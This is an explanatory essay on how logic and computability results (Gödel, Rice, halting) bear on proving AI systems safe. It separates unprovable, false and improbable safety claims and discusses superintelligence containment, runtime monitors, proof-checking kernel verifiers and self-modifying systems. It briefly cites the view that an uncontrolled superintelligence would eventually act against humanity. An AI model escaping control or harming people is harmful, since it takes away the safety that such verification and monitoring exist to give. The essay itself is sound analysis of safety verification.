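# Unprovable, false and improbable as distinct claims about AI safety

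## The three claims and the terms needed to state them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a given system will never do some specified thing. Results in logic and computer science limit such proofs, and the best known are Gödel's incompleteness theorem (1931) and Rice's theorem (1953). Writers on AI risk often cite these theorems, and three separate claims then tend to be confused: that nobody can prove the system safe, that the system is unsafe, and that harm from it is likely.

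An interview from 1 September 2026 shows how easily this happens. Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, asked Roman Yampolskiy whether his odds of AI eventually causing human extinction had changed. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long put them above 99%. He replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. He compared it to the odds of making a perpetual motion device, which anyone would put at zero. He added that the nines in the percentage do not reflect properties of any model.

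On that account, the 99% expresses confidence that a certain kind of machine cannot exist, rather than an estimate of how likely extinction is. If Yampolskiy is right, the probability that somebody builds a controlled superintelligence is zero, but the probability of extinction is a separate matter. A world that never builds superintelligence also never builds a controlled one. For the impossibility of control to lead to extinction, somebody has to build an uncontrolled superintelligence, and it then has to kill everyone.

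Yampolskiy offers a link in the same answer, saying that once an uncontrolled superintelligence exists, "it's a question of time before it decides to do something with us". That may be true, but it is a further premise about how such systems behave and does not follow from the impossibility of control.

Coverage of Yampolskiy's 2024 book merges the claims in the same way. The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says* reported his finding that there is "no proof" that anyone could solve the problem of uncontrollable AI, alongside his warning of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". Yampolskiy describes the event as almost guaranteed but says only that it has the "potential" to cause a catastrophe, and his next remark allows for prosperity as well as extinction. A hurried reader will come away thinking that the catastrophe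 itself is almost guaranteed.

### A small program and its safety claim

A very small system helps here, because every term can have an exact meaning. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run, under the rule that a program must never open the safe. Suppose someone submits the following program. It takes the whole numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on in turn. For each number $n$ it adds up all the divisors of $n$, a sum that mathematicians write $\sigma(n)$, and it tests whether

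$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n, \qquad \text{where } H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n.$$

The program goes on to the next number if the inequality holds and opens the safe if it fails. At $n = 12$ the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds and the program moves on.

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow. A run is the machine following those instructions step by step from a given starting point, and it may never end. The divisor program reads no input and uses no randomness, so it has exactly one run. A chatbot has a different run for every conversation.

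The forbidden event is a precisely specified thing that the program must never do, in this case opening the safe. Write $B(p,t)$ for "program $p$ performs the forbidden event within its first $t$ steps". For any particular $t$ anyone can find out whether $B(p,t)$ holds, by running $p$ for $t$ steps and watching. The safety claim for $p$ is the statement that this never happens, however long the program runs:

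$$S(p): \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ not } B(p,t).$$

If a program has many runs, its safety claim covers all of them. A program is unsafe if its safety claim is false, which means that the forbidden event occurs at some step of at least one run.

Harm is actual damage in the world, and the forbidden event is only a proxy for it. A program might open the safe when it is empty, so that nothing is lost, and thieves might take the money without any program opening the door. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar point about alignment, the goal of making AI systems act on human intentions or values. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can fail to cause any.

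A proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference, specified precisely enough that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes the two systems that matter most here. Peano arithmetic has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of induction. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. Logicians write $T \vdash S(p)$ if a system $T$ contains a proof of the safety claim $S(p)$, and $T \nvdash S(p)$ if it does not.

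A proof system is sound if it never certifies a false claim. If a sound system proves $S(p)$, the safe stays shut. A sound system may still fail to prove a true claim.

The divisor program's inequality comes from the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who showed in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis* that it holds for every $n$ exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) dates Lagarias's result to 2000 and calls it surprising because the inequality uses only elementary terms. The program has therefore been possible to write in a few lines for a quarter of a century, though in that time nobody could have proved that it would leave the safe alone.

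That changed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Together with Lagarias's theorem, the proof establishes that the divisor program is safe. The program itself did not change, and it would never have opened the safe before the proof either.

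The checking also shows what it takes to trust a certificate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, named two worries while the work was going on. Lean is software and can contain bugs, and an author can redefine a symbol so that an impressive statement becomes trivially true. The communities ran the proof through several independent checkers to guard against bugs. Two of these checkers also have a mathematical proof of soundness, which assumes the axioms of set theory. To guard against redefinition, two separate tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Only the first worry concerns soundness. A sound checker can still certify a statement that doesn't mean what its readers think it means, and a safety claim with a badly chosen forbidden event would have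 this fault.

### The three claims

Let $p$ be a program, $T$ a proof system and $E$ a body of evidence. Let $H$ be the statement that $p$ causes a stated kind of harm within a stated period.

| Claim | Formal statement | What it concerns | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is unprovable | $T \nvdash S(p)$ | a proof system | a mathematical argument about what $T$ can prove |
| Safety is false | for some $t$, $B(p,t)$ | the program's behaviour | a run in which the forbidden event occurs, or a proof that there is one |
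| Safety is improbable | $P(H \mid E)$ is high | a probability | evidence about how often, and by what route, harm comes about |

"Improbable" applies to safety, as "unprovable" and "false" do, so calling safety improbable means that harm is likely. A reader who applies the word to harm instead would take it to mean the opposite.

A claim can only be called unprovable relative to a named system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any statement that is unprovable in one system is trivially provable in another, formed by adding the statement as an axiom. This is a poor way to gain confidence in a program, since the new axiom is only as trustworthy as the claim it was meant to support. The system also has to be consistent, because every statement is provable in an inconsistent one. A failed search for a proof, however long, does not show that a claim is unprovable. Showing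 that requires reasoning about the system $T$ as a whole, as Gödel did. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for a century and a half, but that would have been weak grounds for calling the divisor program's safety claim unprovable, and the claim turned out to have a proof.

One run, however, is enough to show that a safety claim is false. Pérez-Acle notes that the certificate can be just the number of steps the program takes to open the safe. Anyone who doubts it can check by running the program for that many steps, which requires almost no proof theory.

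The claim about harm is the hardest of the three to specify. It needs a kind of harm, a period, a threshold for "high", a body of evidence and an account of what the probability is. The divisor program is deterministic, so it either opens the safe or never does. But before November 2026 a careful person could still have held a credence of, say, 0.95 that the safe would stay shut. A credence is a person's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true given their evidence, so it can change while the program stays the same. For an AI system that meets unpredictable users, the probability also depends on real frequencies and on the system's surroundings, including what it has access to and who is on hand to stop it.

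This is why Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion does not give a probability of extinction. Physics rules out perpetual motion machines, so the probability that one exists is zero. An impossibility result about control does not by itself settle whether humans survive, so any estimate of the probability of survival has to draw on other evidence too.

### What people mean by "cannot be proved"

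Even the claim about proof comes in several versions. When someone says that nobody can prove an AI system safe, the speaker may mean any of the following:

- No general procedure exists: no single algorithm answers the safety question correctly for every program, which is the kind of limit Rice's theorem sets.
- No proof exists in a given system: the safety claim is unprovable in Peano arithmetic, say, or in ZFC.
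- Nobody has found a proof: the safety claim is unproved.
- Finding a proof is infeasible: it would take more time or memory than anyone has.
- Nobody has stated safety formally: there is no exact sentence to prove.

A safety claim can be unproved without being unprovable, as the divisor program's was until November 2026. Rice's theorem did not prevent a proof, since Alpöge needed to prove one inequality, not find a procedure for all programs. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, but grants that people can verify a simple program, such as a fixed one for playing tic-tac-toe, from its source code. He calls the tic-tac-toe program safe in every sense.

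A question is infeasible to answer when it can be answered in principle but doing so would take too much computation. A program with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ different states, so after $2^m$ steps it has either opened the safe or begun to repeat itself, in which case it will never open it. For any real computer, then, running the program long enough would in principle settle whether it opens the safe. But with only 300 bits, $2^m$ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Großmann collects infeasibility results for AI. One is that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the network grows. Großmann also notes that these results describe worst cases and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

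A safety claim has to be stated formally before anyone can prove or refute it. "Never open the safe" can be stated that way, but "Act in accordance with human values" cannot, at least not yet. Großmann argues that people disagree about what the target should be, that their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and that the target changes over time, partly because AI systems themselves change people's preferences. Yampolskiy likewise calls safety and security "fuzzy concepts" that are notoriously difficult to measure even in ordinary software. If the objection is that safety has not been formally stated, then strictly speaking it does not show that safety is unprovable, because a sentence must be written down before a proof system can either contain or lack a proof of it.

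Logicians use "undecidable" both for a single sentence that a given system can neither prove nor refute and for a whole class of questions that no algorithm can answer. It is safer to call the single sentence "unsettled" and keep "undecidable" for the class. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) instead uses "unverifiability" for both undecidability and intractability (the infeasible case above). The term suits a theorem that covers both, but a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether a check is impossible or merely requires too much computation. Gumbau Mezquita does, however, say that some systems are safe although a given framework cannot prove it, and allows that one fixed, finite system may still be verifiable.

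"Impossible" also has two meanings. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, as saying that people use the word either for a mathematical proof from stated axioms or for "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always meant the second. Yampolskiy sets out to prove impossibility in the mathematical sense. Yet early in the paper he complains that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable, which is a claim about what people have found so far.

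None of the five readings implies that a system will do something forbidden or that harm has a particular probability. Pérez-Acle, for example, writes that the impossibility theorems do not show that AI agents now in use fail and do not give a probability of harm.

People also make this mistake in the opposite direction, when they conclude that a system is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous. This fails for the same reason, since it moves from what people have proved to a conclusion about what the system does. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that there is no such number. Nobody knows of one below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program passes every test that anyone is likely to run, but whether it is safe remains an open question.

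The two directions differ in one way. If a program opens the safe, a finite record shows it, and even a weak system of arithmetic contains a proof based on that record. So if such a system contained no proof of danger, the program would be safe. But people who say there is no proof of danger nearly always mean the much weaker claim that nobody has found one, often after little searching.

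## What Rice's theorem says about all programs and about one program

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial yes-or-no question about what programs do when they run is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral thesis and published it two years later. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program ever stops is a question about behaviour, because two programs that behave identically must get the same answer. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop instruction, which a machine can answer by reading the program.

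Whether a program ever opens the safe is a non-trivial question about its behaviour, since some programs do and others don't. Rice's theorem covers the outputs that programs compute from their inputs. Opening a safe is an action rather than an output, so strictly the theorem needs an extension, which Pérez-Acle supplies. The safety case also has a short direct proof that relies only on Alan Turing's result about halting.

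### From halting to safety

The halting problem is to decide whether a machine $M$, started on an input $w$, eventually stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every $M$ and $w$. If some algorithm $D$ could, we could write a program $G$ that reads the text of a program and uses $D$ to check whether that program halts when given its own text. $G$ then loops forever if $D$ outputs "halts", and stops if $D$ outputs "runs forever". When $G$ is run on its own text, $D$'s output about $G$ is wrong in either case, so $D$ cannot exist.

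The proof for safety turns a universal safety checker into the impossible $D$:

1. Suppose there is a checker $C$ that reads any program's text, always finishes, and correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Take any machine $M$ and input $w$, and write a program $p_{M,w}$ that simulates $M$ on $w$ and afterwards opens the safe. The simulation has no access to the safe.
3. If $M$ halts on $w$, the simulation ends and $p_{M,w}$ opens the safe. If $M$ runs forever, so does the simulation, and the safe stays shut. So $p_{M,w}$ is unsafe exactly when $M$ halts on $w$.
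4. Give the text of $p_{M,w}$ to $C$. The answer "unsafe" means that $M$ halts on $w$, and "safe" means that it never does.
5. $C$ therefore solves the halting problem for every $M$ and $w$. Nothing can do that, so $C$ does not exist.

Writing out the text of $p_{M,w}$ is a mechanical task that always finishes, and nobody has to run the program. The simulation has to be isolated because $M$ might contain its own instruction to open the safe, and $p_{M,w}$ would then be unsafe for a reason unrelated to halting. The divisor and Goldbach programs have the same structure, since each searches for a counterexample and opens the safe if the search ends.

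The same construction also rules out a weaker checker, one that may run forever on some programs but eventually approves every safe program and never approves an unsafe one. Running $M$ on $w$ alongside the checker on $p_{M,w}$ would settle whether $M$ halts on $w$, because eventually either $M$ would halt or the checker would approve. Pérez-Acle concludes that watching programs run will catch every unsafe one, given enough time, but no procedure can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

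### From all programs to a superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes the state of the world as its input $D$ and acts on the world. A procedure called Harm has to report whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. A second procedure, Control, has to let $R$ run on $D$ if and only if doing so will not harm humans. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then harms humans. HaltHarm is $p_{M,w}$ with harm in place of the safe, and it shows in the same way that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans.

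That result covers all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that its language must contain an operation that harms humans. They infer that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, and their abstract calls total containment "in principle, impossible".

The body of the paper is more careful. It says that no single algorithm can handle every instance of the problem, and predicts that approximate methods could bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though not to zero. It also notes that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none will set off a nuclear war. According to the paper, computability theory cannot tell us whether we will be able to have the same confidence about superintelligence.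 The paper does not claim that a superintelligence would do harm, or that harm is likely.

### One program at a time

The paper drew a lot of press attention, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021. Its main point is that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

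Consider two short algorithms, one that always answers "safe" and one that always answers "unsafe". One of them is correct for the Goldbach program, although nobody knows which. Similarly, for any finite list of programs, there is a correct algorithm that looks up each program's answer in a table. Only a question about infinitely many cases can be undecidable in Turing's sense, so Rice's theorem cannot make the safety of one named program undecidable.

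This doesn't help somebody who has to choose between the two algorithms. That person needs a proof or some other evidence for one of the answers, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether a proof exists for a given program or how long it is. Sometimes the proof is very short. CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Its only instruction prints, so it never opens the safe. A program whose only instruction opens the safe is just as easy to prove unsafe. Both belong to the class of all programs, for which the safety question is undecidable, so belonging to that class can't be a reason to think a program unsafe.

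Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar observation about busy beavers. A busy beaver with $n$ states is a machine that writes as many symbols as any halting machine of its size can, starting from a blank tape. No single algorithm recognises busy beavers for every $n$. They explain that an algorithm can still exist for any particular $n$, but the algorithms have to become more and more complex as $n$ grows. In 2021 they listed the five-state case as open, because about forty machines had not yet been proved to run forever. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

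Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker for trained AI models of a fixed size, even though their developers don't write the program and cannot know in advance which one training will produce. The proof of undecidability needs a class that contains $p_{M,w}$ for every $M$ and $w$, and there are only finitely many neural networks of one fixed size with weights of fixed precision. The developers also need a verdict only on the network they actually got. Reaching that verdict is still a serious practical difficulty, because nobody has a general way of turning billions of weights into a proof about behaviour. This difficulty comes from the network's size and obscurity and does not depend on Rice's theorem.

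### Machines that can run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but reject it for superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must use a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as input. If such a machine can run any program as a subroutine, then verifying it seems to require verifying every program.

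A single program can still give rise to an undecidable problem if its input varies. HaltHarm is one such program. The question "does it do harm on this input?" is undecidable, because each pair of $T$ and $I$ is a new instance of the halting problem. Neither of the two constant algorithms solves it, since there are infinitely many inputs and the right answer varies. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. In Turing's sense of "undecidable", that can only be a claim about an infinite family of questions such as this one.

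But the claim that HaltHarm is safe on all of its runs is known to be false, because HaltHarm harms people when it is given a machine that stops at once. Whenever no algorithm can sort a program's inputs into harmful and harmless, at least one input must be harmful, because otherwise an algorithm that always answers "harmless" would be correct. So in this special case undecidability does imply that the program is unsafe, but only because proving that the inputs cannot be sorted requires a program that already does harm on some of them. The theorem also rules out any control that blocks all the harmful inputs and no others. A control that blocks some harmless inputs as well is still possible, but it makes the program less useful.

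The assumption about superintelligence is also weaker than the argument requires. Any laptop can simulate any Turing machine, up to the limits of its memory. In the proof, running $T$ on $I$ harms nobody, since the simulated machine is cut off from the world, and the harm comes from the next line of HaltHarm. A system could therefore run arbitrary programs in isolation and be safe. Applying the result to a given AI requires showing that the AI will perform a harmful act depending on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, which does not follow from its being able to simulate programs and cause harm.

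CSER answers that engineers can build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would pick routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that people could carry out any program by hand, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do carry out.

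This is enough to answer a claim of impossibility, because a single design that avoids the problem refutes the claim. It is not evidence that developers will choose such a design. Language models that use tools already write and submit code, as Pérez-Acle notes, and much of their value comes from doing so. CSER also writes that it takes deliberate effort to produce a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That seems too strong, since the Goldbach program fits in a few lines, although Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that random programs rarely have this problem. CSER grants that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk". This concern is relevant to harm and does not depend on Rice's theorem.

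### Designing for proof, and systems that change themselves

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem and draw a nearly opposite lesson. They assume a judge function that marks each output of an AI as acceptable or not for the given input. Even then, no verifier can tell, for every AI, whether all its outputs will be acceptable. For any proposed verifier, one can build a model that runs the verifier on its own code, produces a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and produces only good ones otherwise. They conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary models after the fact and instead combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction.

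The simplest construction is a filter that runs the model, applies the judge to the output, and substitutes a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. This works for any model that is sure to finish. The filter makes the system slower and somewhat less useful, and someone still has to write the judge, which is the hard part.

The requirement that the model finish explains the paper's title. A plain neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent puts the model inside a further loop of planning and acting, which may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. They also propose a reward that shrinks over time, but this is a weaker safeguard because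 it guarantees a stop only if the system acts to maximise the reward.

Melo and colleagues also say that other properties become decidable once halting is guaranteed. This is true for their network example, where inputs have a fixed length of $L$ bits and one could in principle try all $2^L$ of them, but not if inputs can be of any length. For example, a program could take a number $n$, simulate $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps, and open the safe if $M$ has halted by then. This program finishes on every input, but it never opens the safe exactly when $M$ never halts on $w$, so safety is undecidable even for programs that always stop. Melo and colleagues do say that a decidable question may still be infeasible to answer, and that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned.

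Gumbau Mezquita objects that their solution covers only one fixed system at a time. Checking a single finite system is decidable, but a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no algorithm can check a property across all possible finite configurations. A system that rewrites itself may move from one configuration to another. The objection is fair for self-modifying systems, but it doesn't affect the result for fixed systems.

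His main addition concerns self-modification, modelled as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program with a given safety property, whether its successor also has that property. The proof assumes that the rule depends only on what programs do and that it turns at least one program with the property into one without it. It applies Rice's theorem a second time, because whether a program keeps its safety status under the rule is itself a non-trivial property of its behaviour.

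This does not establish his conclusion that lasting certification is available only for systems that have stopped changing, which would rule it out for any truly general AI. Suppose the property is that a program answers every question. Suppose also that if a program answers 0 to the first question, or never answers it, its successor never answers anything, and that otherwise its successor adds 1 to every answer. This rule meets his conditions, since it takes the property away from the program that always answers 0. But if the starting program always answers 1, its first successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so on. The system never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that it will go on answering forever. The inference moves from a theorem about all starting programs taken together to a conclusion about each one, which is the same mistake that CSER found in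 the argument about containment. Gumbau Mezquita does state that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

### Checkers that accept only some safe programs

A checker that never approves an unsafe program is sound, even if it sometimes turns away a safe one. Such a checker can be fast, and it is consistent with Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues passed over this option when they wrote that a small error rate was the best one could hope for. Pérez-Acle's exact condition is that a gatekeeper needs a set of programs that a machine can recognise, that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit, and that includes no unsafe program. The set can include or leave out any other safe program.

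The crudest example is a checker that admits a program only if its text contains no instruction to open the safe. This checker is sound, but it rejects the divisor program, which contains the instruction but will never reach it. To measure how many safe programs such a rule rejects, Pérez-Acle classified every machine in a family of very small models. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 were safe, and the rule admitted 71.9% of those. With five states, it admitted only 47.3% of the safe models. It never admitted an unsafe one. The rule therefore rejected about 1,410 of the three-state models, and roughly 520 of those, more than a third, were safe.

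Linux has used a much better checker of this kind for years. Its eBPF facility lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could do serious damage. Before a program runs, the verifier checks that it uses memory safely and is certain to finish. *Keel* (2026) explains that the verifier also rejects safe programs, mainly because it keeps only approximate information about the values a program handles. In particular, it does not track how one value relates to another. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 10 and the program sets $y = 10 - x$. Then $x + y$ is always 10. A checker that stores only a range for each value has 0 to 10 for both, so it must allow for a sum of 20. If the program uses the sum to choose a cell in a block of 16, the checker will reject it, although no run goes past the end of the block.

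Programmers run into this regularly. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made to get past the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of them, the developers had split a program into smaller pieces because the verifier limits how complex a program may be. According to the paper, such rejections have "no implication on the safety of the extension". The 72 cases come from a search for this problem, so they show that it happens but can't be used to estimate what share of all rejected programs is safe.

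*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested five safe programs that each contained an unsafe operation on a branch that no run can reach. The standard verifier rejected all five. An improved version that recognises such branches as dead accepted all five, and it agreed with the standard verifier on 5,563 other test configurations, including 1,514 that both had to reject. The five programs were the same in both tests, so the earlier rejections were due to the standard verifier's limits rather than to the programs being unsafe.

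Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the verifier's error message gives the place where verification stopped. That may not be where the program lost the proof that the verifier required, and nothing dangerous need happen there.

One way to accept more programs is to make the programmer supply the proof. In this approach, called proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the system running it checks the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed this for Linux. When the verifier's own analysis is too coarse, software outside the kernel does the harder reasoning and returns a proof for the kernel to check. *Keel* reports that projects of this kind have let the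 kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound scheme will still reject infinitely many safe programs. Some are rejected because their safety has no proof in the system that the checker uses. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI that had to prove each action safe before taking it could not take a harmless and useful action if the proof was longer than the checker allowed.

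None of this works unless the checker is sound, because approval by an unsound checker is weaker than a proof. Establishing soundness takes work of its own. *Keel* formalised the kernel's proof checker and found 13 previously unknown bugs, some of which could have let unsafe programs in. *BeePL* (2025) notes that the eBPF verifier has both accepted unsafe programs and rejected safe ones, and that it has no formal specification of what it should guarantee.

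### Time limits and finite machines

Rice's theorem assumes programs with no limit on their running time, but operators can set one. If an operator will stop every program after $T$ steps, the safety question is only whether the program opens the safe within $T$ steps. This question is decidable for all programs by the same method, which is to run the program for $T$ steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where opening the safe has no effect. The blockchain platform Ethereum similarly limits the computation of every transaction.

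For many programs, a clever checker can read the code and answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do so for every program and always be right, using a timed version of Turing's argument. Given a checker $D$ and a limit of $T$ steps, we can write a program $d_T$ that runs $D$ on $d_T$'s own code. If $D$ answers "safe", $d_T$ opens the safe, and if $D$ answers "unsafe", $d_T$ does nothing. $D$ is therefore wrong about $d_T$ unless it takes so long that the limit runs out before $d_T$ can act, so an always-correct checker must spend about $T$ steps on this program, up to a constant factor. The program stays short even when $T$ is large, because it only needs to have the number $T$ written into it, and a limit of a trillion steps takes about 40 bits to write down.

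Pérez-Acle also built these programs and ran them against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated a program for the whole limit was right every time. Another simulated only half the limit and approved the program written against it, which opened the safe three steps after the halfway mark. The result applies only to checkers that must always answer, and it does not cover average running time. A check that always takes less time than running the program must therefore sometimes abstain or be wrong.

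Limiting memory gives the same result. A program with $m$ bits of memory must halt or start repeating itself within $2^m$ steps, so the memory limit is in effect a step limit. An always-correct checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some programs of about that size. It also needs more memory than those programs, apart from a fixed allowance. Melo and colleagues describe how anyone who wants certainty about everything faces a regress, because checking every program on one computer takes a bigger computer, and checking every program on that one takes a still bigger one.

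Other papers reach similar conclusions through complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that above a certain level of expressiveness, verifying an AI's safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as an NP-complete problem. Gumbau Mezquita derives an even harder worst case for finite systems and illustrates it with chess, which has around $10^{44}$ positions, far too many to search exhaustively. But hardness, like undecidability, is a property of a family of problems. The theorem behind the chess example covers boards of every size $N \times N$, and on an ordinary board plenty of positions have a forced mate that a beginner can find. Similarly, one AI system might have a short safety proof, a very long one or none at all, whatever the worst case is for systems of its kind.

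An operator who can't get a verdict on a program can still protect the safe with a runtime monitor, which lets the program run but blocks any instruction to open the safe. Pérez-Acle notes that this changes the run instead of judging the program, so the theorems don't rule it out. With a working monitor, even $p_{M,w}$ will leave the safe shut, and nobody needs to know whether $M$ halts.

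## Safe programs whose safety cannot be proved

A runtime monitor protects the safe without establishing whether the program's safety claim is true. A proof of the claim would show in advance that the monitor will never have to block anything. Rice's theorem does not settle whether a given program has such a proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every sound proof system that includes a little arithmetic fails to prove some true safety claims. For any given system, we can write down a safe program whose safety it cannot prove.

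### Gödel's theorem as a statement about safety

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Gödel's first incompleteness theorem with J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement. Any consistent proof system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. A system refutes a sentence by proving its negation, and a consistent system never both proves and refutes the same sentence. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. It has only seven axioms, which cover adding one, addition and multiplication, and no induction principle. Peano arithmetic contains Q, and ZFC can reproduce it.

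Gödel's theorem does not apply to every theory. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski showed that the theory of the real numbers is complete with both operations. If a neural network uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, it is therefore always possible to prove or disprove, within the theory of the real numbers, that some input in a given range pushes the network's output above a given threshold, although the calculation may be infeasible. Gödel's theorem becomes relevant when the network is part of a program that can run without limit.

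Because safety is undecidable, no sound system $T$ can prove every true safety claim. Suppose $T$ could. A search through all possible texts for a proof of $S(p)$ in $T$ would then eventually approve every safe program $p$ and never an unsafe one. Running $p$ in a sandbox alongside the search would eventually expose it if it were unsafe, so the two together would always determine whether $p$ is safe. The reduction from the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

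So at least one safe program $p$ has no proof of $S(p)$ in $T$. Since $S(p)$ is true and $T$ is sound, $T$ does not refute it either, so $S(p)$ is unsettled in $T$. There must be infinitely many such programs, because otherwise the search could include a list of them.

### A program that searches for its own certificate

That argument shows that such programs exist without naming one. Gödel's own proof does produce a specific sentence, and Pérez-Acle builds the corresponding program. Fix a sound system $T$ and let $q$ be a program that works as follows:

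1. It writes out its own text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible in any general-purpose language.
2. It goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and tests whether each one is a proof in $T$ of $S(q)$, the claim that $q$ never opens the safe.
3. If it finds such a proof, it opens the safe.

Suppose that $T$ contained a proof of $S(q)$. The search would eventually find it, and $q$ would open the safe. $S(q)$ would then be false, but a sound system never proves a false claim. So $T$ contains no proof of $S(q)$. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, which makes $S(q)$ true but unprovable in $T$.

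The last paragraph could prove $q$ safe, although $T$ cannot, because it assumed that $T$ is sound, and $T$ cannot supply that premise. A sound system is always consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic than Q cannot prove its own consistency. If we add "$T$ is consistent" to $T$ as an axiom, the resulting system $T'$ proves $S(q)$. The program $q$ stays harmless because it still searches for proofs in $T$. But $T'$ cannot prove the safety of the corresponding program that searches for proofs in $T'$. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls systems like these "essentially incomplete", since every extension with a recognisable set of axioms is incomplete too.

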